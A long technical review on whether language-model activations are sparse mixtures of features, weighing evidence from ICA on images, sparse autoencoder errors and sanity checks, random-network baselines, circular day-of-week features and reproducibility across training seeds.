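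In *Factorial coding of natural images*, Bethge (2006) tested how well ICA achieves its goal of making components independent. He used the multi-information, which measures the total statistical dependence among components and is zero only if they are independent. He compared ICA with several methods that remove only correlations, including a random whitening transformation. For patches from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 pixels, ICA's extra gain over these methods was always less than 2%.

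Other researchers had reported much larger gains, including an advantage of more than 100% for colour images. Eichhorn and colleagues therefore used the same colour photographs as the study that reported this advantage. They also compared ICA with a model that has no edges in it, a "round" distribution that, like the volume example, looks the same in every direction after whitening. They measured log-loss, the average number of bits per component needed to describe new patches under each model, where lower is better.

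| Result, in bits per component | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence that random whitening removes | 4.07 | 3.13 |
| Further dependence that ICA removes | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Log-loss saved by ICA, relative to random whitening | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Log-loss saved by the round model, relative to random whitening | 0.28 | 0.29 |

ICA's extra gain in removing dependence was about 3% for colour and 2% for grey. The round model, with two parameters to adjust after whitening, fitted the colour patches better than ICA, which had more than 10,000. Eichhorn and colleagues could not reproduce the large advantage for colour or tell where it had come from.

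They also tested independence directly by shuffling. In a table with one row for each ICA component and one column for each patch, shuffling every row separately keeps each component's distribution the same but destroys any dependence between components. If the components were already independent, shuffling would not change the table's statistics. Random mixtures of the shuffled components were almost Gaussian, as the central limit theorem predicts for independent quantities. The same mixtures of the unshuffled components had the sharp peak and heavy tails of a Laplace distribution. The team could therefore show that the components were far from independent without looking at any of the edges.

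Lyu and Simoncelli used kurtosis in a similar way. They measured it along many random directions in blocks of filtered pixels from photographs and in two artificial data sets, one round and the other made of independent components. In small blocks of the independent data, excess kurtosis ranged from about 2 to 13, depending on how closely the direction lined up with a component. The average for the photographs was close to that for the round data and clearly higher than that for the independent data. Kurtosis varied a little more in the photographs than in the round data, so the photographs were not perfectly round.

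The answer also depended on distance. For pairs of pixels less than 16 apart, removing correlations removed at most about 20% of the dependence, and for the closest pairs ICA removed no more. Adjusting the length of each whitened pair, to undo variations in contrast, removed almost all of it. For pairs more than about 32 pixels apart, the filtered values were already nearly independent, and adjusting the length increased the dependence. In *Reducing statistical dependencies in natural signals using radial Gaussianization* (2009), Lyu and Simoncelli found the same pattern in recordings of animal calls and other natural sounds. Adjusting the length removed nearly all the dependence between values less than half a millisecond apart, but increased it between values more than 2.5 milliseconds apart.

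The independent-source model behind ICA is therefore false for small patches of photographs, even though the features it returned were easy to recognise and resembled real neurons' responses. The case against sparse coding is weaker. Olshausen and Field's model allowed more atoms than pixels and included noise, and Eichhorn and colleagues noted that nobody had compared its log-loss with ICA's. They expected the sparse coding model to do as well as the round model or even better. A sparse mixture also stays sparse when contrast varies, as explained above.

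The edges were also not just artefacts. In preliminary work, the same group found that combining edge filters with contrast adjustment improved results by about 10%, although adjusting the contrast alone came within 2% of that.

### Formal tests of independence

Statisticians were slow to turn such comparisons into formal tests. *Estimating Mutual Information* notes that the most basic question about ICA's output, how independent the components actually are, had attracted little interest. Matteson and Tsay's *Independent Component Analysis via Distance Covariance* (2013) introduced a test for whether independent components exist, based on distances between data points.

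Hallin, Meintanis and Nordhausen (2024), in *Consistent Distribution-Free Affine-Invariant Tests for the Validity of Independent Component Models*, found that the result of that test depends on the arbitrary order of the components. Their own test runs ICA, then compares the components' joint distribution with the one they would have if they were independent. They shuffle each component separately, much as Eichhorn and colleagues did, to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. With enough data, the test will detect any kind of dependence.

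These tests were not designed for large networks. Liu, Wang and Lopes (2026), in *A Goodness-of-Fit Test for Independent Component Models in High Dimensions*, point out that all the earlier examples had at most 20 dimensions. Their test is the first with a proof that it works when the dimension grows in proportion to the number of samples. It relies on a relation between the length of a data vector and the tails of its coordinates. For whitened data in p dimensions, the relation is

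(variance of ‖x‖² − 2p)/p = average excess kurtosis of the coordinates.

With 100 coordinates instead of two, the volume example gives 25.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right. The gap is large because changing the volume alters all the coordinates at once, whereas changes in independent coordinates would mostly average out. In simulations with 400 samples and up to 600 dimensions, the test wrongly rejected independent data about 5% of the time, as intended, and its rejection rate approached 100% as the data became round. In gene activity data from four human tissues, the test found strong evidence against the model once a sample included 70 or more genes.

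The test is unsuitable for network activations as it stands, because the rotation in a network is unknown. Liu and colleagues assume that the mixing matrix is the symmetric square root of the covariance matrix, which leaves no unknown rotation. If two Laplace sources are mixed at 45 degrees, the left-hand side is 3 and the right-hand side is 1.5, so with enough data the test would reject a valid ICA mixture. The same limitation applies to the gene data, where the test may have rejected the choice of axes rather than independence.

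*Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) applied ICA to word embeddings, which are closer to the vectors inside language models. Each embedding is a list of 300 numbers that represents a word. For every pair of components, the paper measured the average of S₁²S₂², which is 1 if the components are independent and 1.25 in the volume example. The components were uncorrelated but not independent, and the amount of dependence varied from pair to pair.

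### What anyone has measured in raw activations

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the sparse generative model on a language model's raw activations in 2025 or 2026. The nearest results describe the shapes of activation distributions. *Expected Attention* (2025) found that the activations entering a transformer's main components look roughly Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers, and cites evidence that activations inside those components look more like a Laplace distribution. Neither shape settles the question, because a coordinate can look Gaussian whether it sums many sparse sources or contains only Gaussian noise, and a varying scale shared across coordinates can produce heavy tails even without sparse sources.

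*Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) examined all the coordinates together. It took 5,000 vectors from each of several sources, kept the 128 directions with the most variance and whitened them. Its measure of excess kurtosis is

(average of ‖x‖⁴)/128² − (1 + 2/128),

which is zero for Gaussian data and rises as the lengths of the vectors become more variable. The values were 0.07 to 0.13 for the vectors that language models use to represent input tokens, before any layer has processed them, and 0.28 to 0.49 for activations from image models. A separate test rejected a Gaussian shape for nearly all the individual directions.

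These figures rule out exactly Gaussian data, but very different structures can produce the same single number for the whole cloud. In 128 dimensions, the volume example would score about 0.25. So would a large dictionary of independent sources with an average of four active at a time, if all the active sources were equally strong and the atoms equally long after whitening.

Kurtosis measured in separate directions could distinguish a sparse mixture from round data, because it is the same in every direction in round data but higher along the atoms of a sparse mixture. Random directions, which Lyu and Simoncelli used for photographs, would help little with a very large dictionary. With 65,536 independent sources in 1,000 dimensions, 32 active on average, and the same assumptions about strength and length, the excess kurtosis is about 0.57 along an atom but 0.09 in almost any random direction.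 A researcher would have to search half of the activations for directions with unusually high kurtosis and confirm them in the other half.

Finding such directions would be evidence against round data, but it would not prove that the activations were sparse mixtures. The few coordinates with extreme values that Elhage and colleagues reported could produce the same result, so the researcher would have to exclude them. Finding such directions also would not show that training had created the structure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that multiplying a sparse mixture Dz by a matrix W gives (WD)z, another mixture of the same sources. Random weights can therefore preserve structure already in the input.

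### The error that sparse autoencoders leave

Without direct tests, the best evidence that the model does not fit comes from the error, the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. If activations were sparse mixtures plus unstructured noise, and the SAE had found the atoms, the error should be mostly noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on SAEs for three language models, using about 247,000 activations. They fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activation, and it accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar map predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

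Some of this predictability is unavoidable, because the error is part of the activation. If noise made up a fifth of the variance in every direction, a linear map could predict a fifth of the noise. But the errors of many of the SAEs were much more predictable than that, and the team concluded that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

Larger dictionaries help, but apparently only up to a point. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, the fitted curve for the share of variance left unexplained was

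0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317),

where W is the number of units in the SAE. Increasing W from 16,000 to a million reduces the share from about 31% to 22%, and even an infinitely wide SAE would leave 18.6%. The part of the error that no linear map could predict stayed close to 12% of the variance at every width, provided that the number of active units was the same.

This nonlinear error does not seem to consist of atoms that a larger dictionary would recover. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on it, the reconstructions were worse than for the linear part and the features were harder to interpret. A slower search for the best combination of existing atoms reduced the error only slightly, so a poor encoder cannot be the main cause. Leaving the error out still worsened the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

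The obvious interpretation is that part of each activation is not a sparse mixture. That part could be dense, with many small contributions at once, as researchers at OpenAI had speculated when they found a similar floor. Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee weakens as the remainder grows, and an error with 12% of the variance is not small, since its length is about 35% of the activation's typical length.

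An SAE can also leave a large error even when the model is true. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used artificial sparse mixtures with up to 10,000 sources. Given the true atoms, a standard algorithm recovered the sources well, scoring at least 0.83 out of 1. Learning the atoms from the data was harder. Classical dictionary learning worked with up to about 1,000 sources, and the paper names learning at larger scales as the main unsolved problem. A persistent error therefore shows that SAEs do not fit the activations. To show that no sparse dictionary fits them, a researcher would have to try much better algorithms and find that the same error remains.

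Reconstruction errors that vary with position in a text may be more revealing. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that the standard SAE objective assumes that sources are independent across tokens and that the number of active sources stays roughly constant. But a model accumulates information as it processes a long passage, so later activations may need more sources than earlier ones. Engels and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, which fits this explanation. x = Az could still hold with more active sources at later tokens, but with enough of them the mixture would no longer be sparse.

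*Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) turned the idea of misfit into explicit predictions for a transformer that forecasts time series. If one of the transformer's layers held many sparse features in superposition, an SAE with four times as many units as the layer should do much better than one with half as many, the larger SAE should use most of its units, and changing individual features should noticeably change the forecast. The paper concluded that the transformer did not need superposition. Testing predictions that could fail is an advantage over reporting recognisable features, but a weak SAE could make these predictions fail even if superposition were present.

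### Features that form circles

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for features that need at least two dimensions and found days, months and years arranged in circles. They grouped SAE atoms that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting point clouds.

They call a feature reducible if it splits into simpler parts that either are statistically independent, like the latitude and longitude of places, or never occur together, like breeds of dog. To test for independence, they rotate a two-dimensional cloud of points and find the angle at which its coordinates carry the least information about each other. This is the problem ICA solves, restricted to a single plane. To test for parts that never occur together, they look for a direction along which as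 many points as possible are close to zero.

In GPT-2, the points on all three circles were in the right order. For the days of the week, no rotation brought the mutual information between the coordinates below 0.95 bits, and no direction put more than 47.5% of the points close to zero. Both results suggest that the feature is irreducible.

A circle fails the two-dimensional test for the same reason as the volume example. If the seven days of the week are equally common and evenly spaced around a circle, the whitened points have an excess kurtosis of −1.5 in every direction and a cross-cumulant of −0.5 in every basis, so no rotation makes the coordinates independent.

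Engels and colleagues also found that two more recent models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use these circles. Altering the circular representation changed the models' answers to questions that involve counting forward in days or months. This is stronger evidence than the shape alone, which SAEs had helped them to find.

Still, the circles do not refute x = Az. A dictionary can have seven atoms, one for each day, and represent a day by activating its atom or a point between two days by activating both of theirs. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their version of the superposition hypothesis, which allows features with several dimensions, is a stricter form of the original. Data that satisfy their version therefore also satisfy the original.

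The conditions of the recovery theorems are harder to meet. Neighbouring days on an even circle are about 51 degrees apart, an overlap of 0.62, but Chen and colleagues require atoms that are nearly perpendicular. Hillar and Sommer's condition also fails if activations have two or more active atoms. Any three atoms in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of the whole dictionary is at most 3. Engels and colleagues say the days may form a cone in three dimensions, which would raise the limit to 4, but the condition would still fail. So the sparse generative model could describe these activations even though the theorems would not guarantee that an SAE had found the right atoms.

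### Angles that carry meaning

The order of the days raises a wider objection. In an essay written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Jake Mendel asks what a complete explanation of a network's activations would include. Suppose someone had a perfect SAE, a clear description of every feature and a record of when each was active, and used these to build replacement activations with the atoms pointing in random directions. The replacement would lose the order of the days and the tendency of features with related meanings to point in similar directions, which is clear in maps of SAE atoms.

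Mendel argues that the superposition hypothesis does not explain this structure. Under that hypothesis, atoms overlap only because there is not enough room for them all to be perpendicular, and the particular angles between them should reflect only which features tend to occur together.

Mendel also describes how SAEs could succeed without sparse atoms being fundamental. In a space where each sentence is a point and distance reflects difference in meaning, sentences about blue boats would lie near those about other blue things and those about other boats. An SAE might find features for "blue" and "boat" because the meanings form clusters, even though distance, not a dictionary, organised the space. Mendel thinks this becomes less plausible as SAEs improve, because an accurate sparse description would be harder to explain with other theories.

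One reply is that superposition can produce meaningful angles when features are correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), small networks compressed realistic data whose features often occurred together. Interference between such features can be useful because the presence of one is evidence for the other. The networks therefore gave related features similar directions, which produced clusters of related meanings and arranged the months in a circle. A reviewer of Mendel's essay had anticipated this reply and thought it conceded too much, because a full table of the features' correlations contains nearly all the interesting structure.

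Meaningful angles between the columns of A are compatible with x = Az, because the model lets the columns point anywhere. They do count against the idea that features overlap only because space is limited. If the angles arise because some features often occur together, the data can still be a sparse mixture, but the sources lack the independence that ICA requires, and many pairs may occur together too often for the recovery guarantee that Chen and colleagues proved.

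## Whether the same results would appear if the assumption were false

Experiments with random networks, random dictionaries and artificial data have begun to show how often recognisable features, accurate reconstructions and successful edits would appear if activations were not sparse mixtures. Most of these experiments, however, test something slightly different than this.

### What a good score is worth

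The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio,

P(result | model true) / P(result | model false).

Multiplying the odds that the model is true by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result. In the sceptic's illustration, the two chances were 95% and 90%, so the ratio is about 1.06, which raises a 50% probability only to about 51%. Ten independent results like this would raise it to 63%, but several scores for one SAE are not independent, because they all measure the same dictionary on the same activations.

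A bad score on the same test would be stronger evidence than a good one. It would occur 5% of the time if the model were true and 10% if it were false, so it would halve the odds that the model is true, lowering the probability from 50% to 33%. A test that almost every SAE passes can therefore provide evidence against the model but very little evidence for it.

A researcher needs data for which the sparse generative model is true to estimate the numerator of the ratio, and data for which it is false to estimate the denominator. Data of the second kind are much harder to find in the literature.

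### Scores when the model is true

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They trained TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on these activations, each with 3,200 units and a target of 20 active. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a batch of inputs instead of within each input. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so the first units alone must give a rough reconstruction.

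When all the atoms were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no atoms, and BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. When some atoms were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the atoms and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The rarest atoms were active about once in 300,000 samples.

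TopK recovered the atoms when they were equally common, so those data contained enough information to identify them, and the other designs' failures came from the designs themselves. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input allows fewer alternative solutions.

Explaining 71% of the variance is also weaker evidence than it seems. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions removes about 12% of a random vector's squared length. If 20 directions each removed only 6% of what remained, together they would remove 71%. A step-by-step search through a random dictionary could probably do this on data with no sparse sources. An SAE's encoder doesn't search step by step, so only an experiment could show how much variance it would explain on such data.

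Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made the artificial data more like language. Their benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are far more common than others, some tend to occur together, and some can appear only with a more general one, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They trained SAEs with 4,096 units and scored each unit by F1, which is 1 when a unit is active on exactly the right inputs. The best SAE design averaged about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs had not isolated.

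They also tested an SAE that chooses its atoms one at a time, each to reduce the remaining error. When they put the same number of atoms into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved but its atoms became less accurate. This kind of search can use chance overlaps between directions to fit data whose atoms it has not found.

SAEs can do badly even when the sparse generative model is true, so their failures on language models are only weak evidence against it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, "not in the representation hypothesis". Their results cannot establish this for language models, where the hypothesis could be false and the SAEs could also be poor. Their SAEs also had only a quarter as many units as there were atoms, so not every atom could have its own unit.

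### When the answer key is wrong

Scoring an SAE on artificial data assumes that the data determine the designer's intended features. Suppose a designer places four features in a plane, with x₁ pointing right, x₂ left, y₁ up and y₂ down. Every data point combines one x feature with one y feature. If the two always have equal strength, every point lies on a diagonal. As with the coloured shapes, the sparsity penalty then favours one atom for each combination, pointing along its diagonal, and nothing in the data favours the designer's axes.

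If the two strengths instead vary independently, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the points fill a square. ICA would recover the designer's axes, because the horizontal and vertical positions are independent and not Gaussian. But an SAE's penalty is still lower for the diagonals, because with atoms of unit length the weights add up to 0.94 on average, compared with 1 for the designer's atoms. Which pair of axes is recovered therefore depends on whether the analyst chooses independence or a small total weight as the criterion.

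The sparse recovery theorem would not settle the matter, because its condition on the atoms fails when they lie in a plane and two are active, as happened with the days of the week. A low recovery rate is therefore a clear failure only if the data determine the atoms, as they did in the experiment where TopK recovered 99.9%.

### Dead salmon and null models

Researchers can run a method on a null model to learn what it reports when there is nothing to find. In a well-known example from 2009, a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that appeared to respond. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number that would appear to respond by chance.

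*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an early language model, after replacing all its weights with random ones. Several of the randomized model's internal measurements correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on its activations predicted this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The classifier's result is harder to dismiss as chance, because a random network can still pass on information about the words it receives.

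The paper lists several null models, including networks with random weights in one block or throughout, partly trained networks, and randomly rotated activations. Each is suited to testing a different claim. Rotated activations are a good null for claims about individual neurons but useless for testing the sparse generative model, because rotation doesn't change whether that model is true.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

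Heap, Lawson and colleagues, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on five versions of the Pythia language models, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The first version was the ordinary trained model. In the second, they replaced every weight with Gaussian noise, keeping the mean and variance of each original matrix. The third was the same as the second but kept the learned token vectors. The fourth was the model before any training. The fifth, their control, was the trained model with a fresh Gaussian vector in place of each token's usual one, so the same token had a different vector every time it appeared.

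They scored the features automatically. One language model read passages that activated a unit and wrote a description of the unit. A model then used only that description to judge whether marked tokens in passages activated the unit. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had similar interpretability scores, while the Gaussian control scored close to chance. SAEs on the randomised models also reconstructed activations about as well as those on the trained model, but SAEs on the control often did far worse. In the smallest models, the randomised versions had noticeably lower interpretability scores than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed with model size.

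Another measure did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. For each SAE unit, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of how its activity was distributed over different tokens. A unit that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models it stayed lower, and many units responded to only one token or a few.

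Showing that a feature is abstract requires both high entropy and a description that predicts the feature's activity. High entropy alone is not enough, because it was also high throughout the Gaussian control, where the units had no stable connection with the text. A feature with both would be evidence of what training had added, but the activations might still not be sparse mixtures.

### Why random networks score well

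Activations from the randomised transformers are a poor example of data that violates the sparse generative model. Before the first layer, a Pythia activation is the vector for the current token. It fits x = Az exactly, with one atom per token and one source active at a time, whether the vectors are learned or random. The residual stream carries this vector through the later layers.

The size of the SAEs may partly explain why the gap narrowed in larger models. Heap and colleagues gave each SAE 64 times as many units as the layer had dimensions. Each SAE for the smallest Pythia model had about 33,000 units, fewer than one for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while each SAE for the largest had about 262,000, more than five per token. A large SAE could therefore give every token its own easily described unit.

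Their toy experiments explore how sparse structure might survive random layers. A matrix W turns a sparse mixture Dz into another sparse mixture, (WD)z. This argument doesn't apply to a network's nonlinear steps, but the sparse structure may still survive them. The experiments mixed three heavy-tailed sources in two dimensions, which gave a cloud of points with arms along the atoms. After the points passed through a small random network, the arms were still there, with fewer points between them than before.

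In a larger test, they trained SAEs on sparse mixtures and on Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation, before and after passing the data through a random network. They varied the sparsity penalty and compared how sparse the codes were at each level of explained variance. The SAEs coded the sparse mixtures far more sparsely than the Gaussian data before the network, but the difference was slight after it. They also tested word vectors from GloVe, an older method for representing words. Before the network, these could be coded more sparsely than Gaussian data, but by a smaller margin than the sparse mixtures. Both the word vectors and the Gaussian data became easier to code sparsely after a random network.

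The ReLU may be part of the reason. On Gaussian inputs centred on zero, each hidden unit outputs zero about half the time. The network's output is a sum of fixed directions, one per hidden unit, each weighted by that unit's output, so about half the weights are zero. With 400 hidden units and 100 outputs, about 200 directions would be active at once, far too many for the recovery theorems. But the output is no longer Gaussian, and an SAE may be able to exploit the difference.

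The result for Gaussian inputs comes closest of these to estimating how well an SAE scores when the model is false. It shows that an SAE can find fairly sparse codes in data that wasn't built from a small number of active sources. But the Gaussian data matched only the mean and standard deviation of the other data. An SAE can also use correlations, so part of the original gap could have come from them instead of sparse sources.

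### Two readings of the random-network result

Heap's results may mean that the scores are uninformative, or that the SAEs correctly found sparse structure that came from the text.

The Apollo Research essay *activation space interpretability may be doomed* helps explain how structure could come from the text by distinguishing features of the activations from features of the model. Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve, but it treats them as unrelated. Studying its activations would reveal the curve, even though the network doesn't use it. Similarly, an SAE might find features for individual words because text consists of words, regardless of what a network does with them. On this reading, the sparse generative model could be true of both random and trained networks, and their similar scores would not be evidence against it.

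In an example from the same essay that supports the sceptic, activations lie along a smooth curve in ten dimensions. An SAE with 500 units could divide the curve into short segments, each with its own unit, although the curve has no natural divisions. On a circle, for instance, 20 evenly spaced atoms, with only one active at a time, explain 99.2% of the variance of points spread evenly along it. If the circle represented the time of year, each atom would cover about 18 days and have an obvious label, such as "early April". Sparsity, reconstruction and interpretability would all be excellent, yet the set of atoms would be no more correct than the same set rotated by a few degrees.

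The interpretability score fell almost to chance in the Gaussian control, where tokens no longer had fixed vectors, so the score is at least somewhat informative. But it would have fallen for any data with no stable link to the text, sparse or not. The control removed both the input's sparse structure and its connection with words, so it cannot show which of them the score depends on.

Researchers who defended SAEs mostly blamed the scoring. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter points out that features for single tokens are the easiest to describe, because "activates on this token" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. All three examples the commenter found in the paper's appendix for random networks were of this kind. Trained networks also have features for a token's position in the text, which the commenter says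 a random network would not have. According to the discussion, Anthropic had also tried random weights in its first SAE study in 2023. Its researchers also found many single-token features but could make little sense of the rest, and concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone provides.

Single-token features also occur in trained models. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million features from five models and found them concentrated in layer 0, the start of the network. This supports the reply, because a score that is higher for such features would tend to be high for a random network. The reply is a good defence of the claim that training produces more interesting features. But it does not show that the high scores are evidence for sparse mixtures, since it attributes them to how easy the features are to describe.

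### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their frozen-decoder baseline, the atoms stayed at their random starting directions while the encoder learned when to use them. In the frozen-encoder baseline, each unit responded to a fixed random direction, and training adjusted only the decoder and the threshold at which units became active. In the soft-frozen baseline, the atoms could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions.

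They compared these baselines with ordinary SAEs on reconstruction, interpretability, probing and editing. The probing test finds the single unit that best predicts a label, such as the language of a text, and measures its accuracy. The editing test replaces part of one word's SAE code with the corresponding part of another's. A good edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken in Paris.

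In the headline figures, the baselines score 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The baseline scores do not all come from the same baseline. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active units, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
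|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Across two language models, trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, although some of the gaps are uncomfortably small.

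The soft-frozen atoms were also less random than they sound. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random atom has essentially no chance of starting with a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more to any given feature. But an atom can move part of the way towards a feature. If r is its starting direction and f is a feature perpendicular to r, the atom can become 0.8r + 0.6f, which keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with r and has a similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder could therefore learn a great deal. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31 with the feature, and under that limit the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

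The fully frozen decoder gives a cleaner comparison, but its encoder could still learn. The encoder controls when a unit is active, and interpretability and probing scores depend on that, so high scores are weak evidence about the direction of the unit's atom. The frozen encoder is a stricter test for those two measures. About 30% of its units scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so a substantial minority of random directions respond to recognisable things.

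These baselines show that good scores often do not establish that an SAE has learned its dictionary. They do not test whether activations are sparse mixtures, because the trained SAEs and the baselines used the same activations, so the sparse generative model is either true for both or false for both. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. Random baselines can also calibrate measures of agreement between runs, as *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* proposes.

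### Controlling false discoveries

In an SAE with thousands of units, some will correlate with almost any label by chance, just as the salmon's brain had spots that seemed to respond to photographs. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem with knockoffs, a statistical method that creates a fake partner for each feature. The fakes have the same correlations with one another as the real features, but no connection with the label beyond what the real features supply. The method then trains a classifier on both sets and keeps the features that outperform their partners by a wide enough margin.

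Enkhbayar took the 512 most active units of an SAE for the smallest Pythia model and looked for those that helped identify positive film reviews. The method selected 129, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average. To meet that target, no more than 11 fakes could have beaten their real units by the margin required for selection.

The guarantee depends on how well the fakes imitate the real features. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, although SAE features are often exactly zero and never negative. The paper also describes the other 75% of the features as noise or spurious correlations, but this does not follow from the test. A feature for Arabic script might be real but useless for judging English film reviews, and the test may also have missed features that did help.

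Even with ideal knockoffs, the method would test only whether a feature has its own association with a label. A neuron or a principal component could pass the same test. Knockoffs can therefore make a list of sentiment features more reliable, but the length of that list is not evidence for or against the activations being sparse mixtures.

### The missing control

A direct test needs artificial activations that resemble the real ones in every respect that might help an SAE, except that they lack sparse sources. None of the experiments above includes such a control. The simplest version would match the covariance and the heaviness of the tails. After subtracting the mean from the real activations, a researcher could generate each artificial one as

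x̃ = C^½ · r · u,

where C is the covariance matrix of the real activations, u is a random direction, and r is the length of a randomly chosen real activation after whitening. These data have the same correlations as the real ones and the same variation in overall length. Like the round model of photographs, they have heavy tails but no preferred directions after whitening. The researcher would also need to deal with the few coordinates that take extreme values, perhaps by removing them from both data sets.

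This control would work for reconstruction and sparsity but not for interpretability, because the artificial activations have no connection with any text. An experimenter could add one by shuffling the tokens of a large body of text, giving every token a fixed random vector, and forming each activation by adding the vectors of the last 500 tokens, with weights that fade slowly. Hundreds of atoms would then be active at once, but each activation would still depend on the tokens before it. The shuffling matters because ordinary passages have topics, which could introduce sparse structure. A linear transformation and a rescaling could then match the covariance and lengths of the artificial activations to those of the real ones.

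Shortening the window from 500 tokens to one would turn the dense mixture into an exactly sparse one. The researcher could train the same SAE at each window length and see where its scores began to fall. If the scores hardly changed, they would not be evidence of sparsity. They would be good evidence if they fell sharply and the real activations scored like the sparse version.

Suppose that 80% of SAEs trained on sparse data reached the score found for a real network, but only 2% of those trained on dense data did. The likelihood ratio would be 40, which would raise a prior probability of 50% to about 98%. But this compares the sparse generative model with only one alternative. Activations could also lie on curves or form clusters, and an SAE might score well on such data, as the example of the circle suggests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose building artificial data under several such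 hypotheses and comparing how SAEs behave on each with how they behave on language models.

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is an average over all the ways the model could be false, weighted by how plausible each is. If dense mixtures and curves were equally plausible alternatives, and 70% of SAEs trained on curves reached the same score, the average would be 36%. The ratio would then fall from 40 to about 2.2, and the score would raise a prior probability of 50% only to 69%.

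## What agreement between separately trained dictionaries shows

An SAE starts training from random weights. If activations are sparse mixtures of a single set of atoms, and SAEs find those atoms, then training again from a different random start, or seed, should return the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 units from different seeds on the same activations from a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features in one run also appeared in another.

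The order of an SAE's units is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that pairs the units of two SAEs to maximize their average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. In a smaller SAE for Pythia 160M, 42% of features were shared. Even across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

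Some of the unshared features were easy to label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

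SAEs may be more reproducible than the 30% figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 units on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or hardly any, and removing those that rarely reappeared had little effect on reconstruction.

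### The same atoms with different codes

Two runs can also find identical atoms and disagree about which ones are active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this by placing four atoms in one plane. For example, with atoms along (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, ½) and (½, 1),

(3, 2) = 3(1, 0) + 2(0, 1) = 2⅔(1, ½) + ⅔(½, 1).

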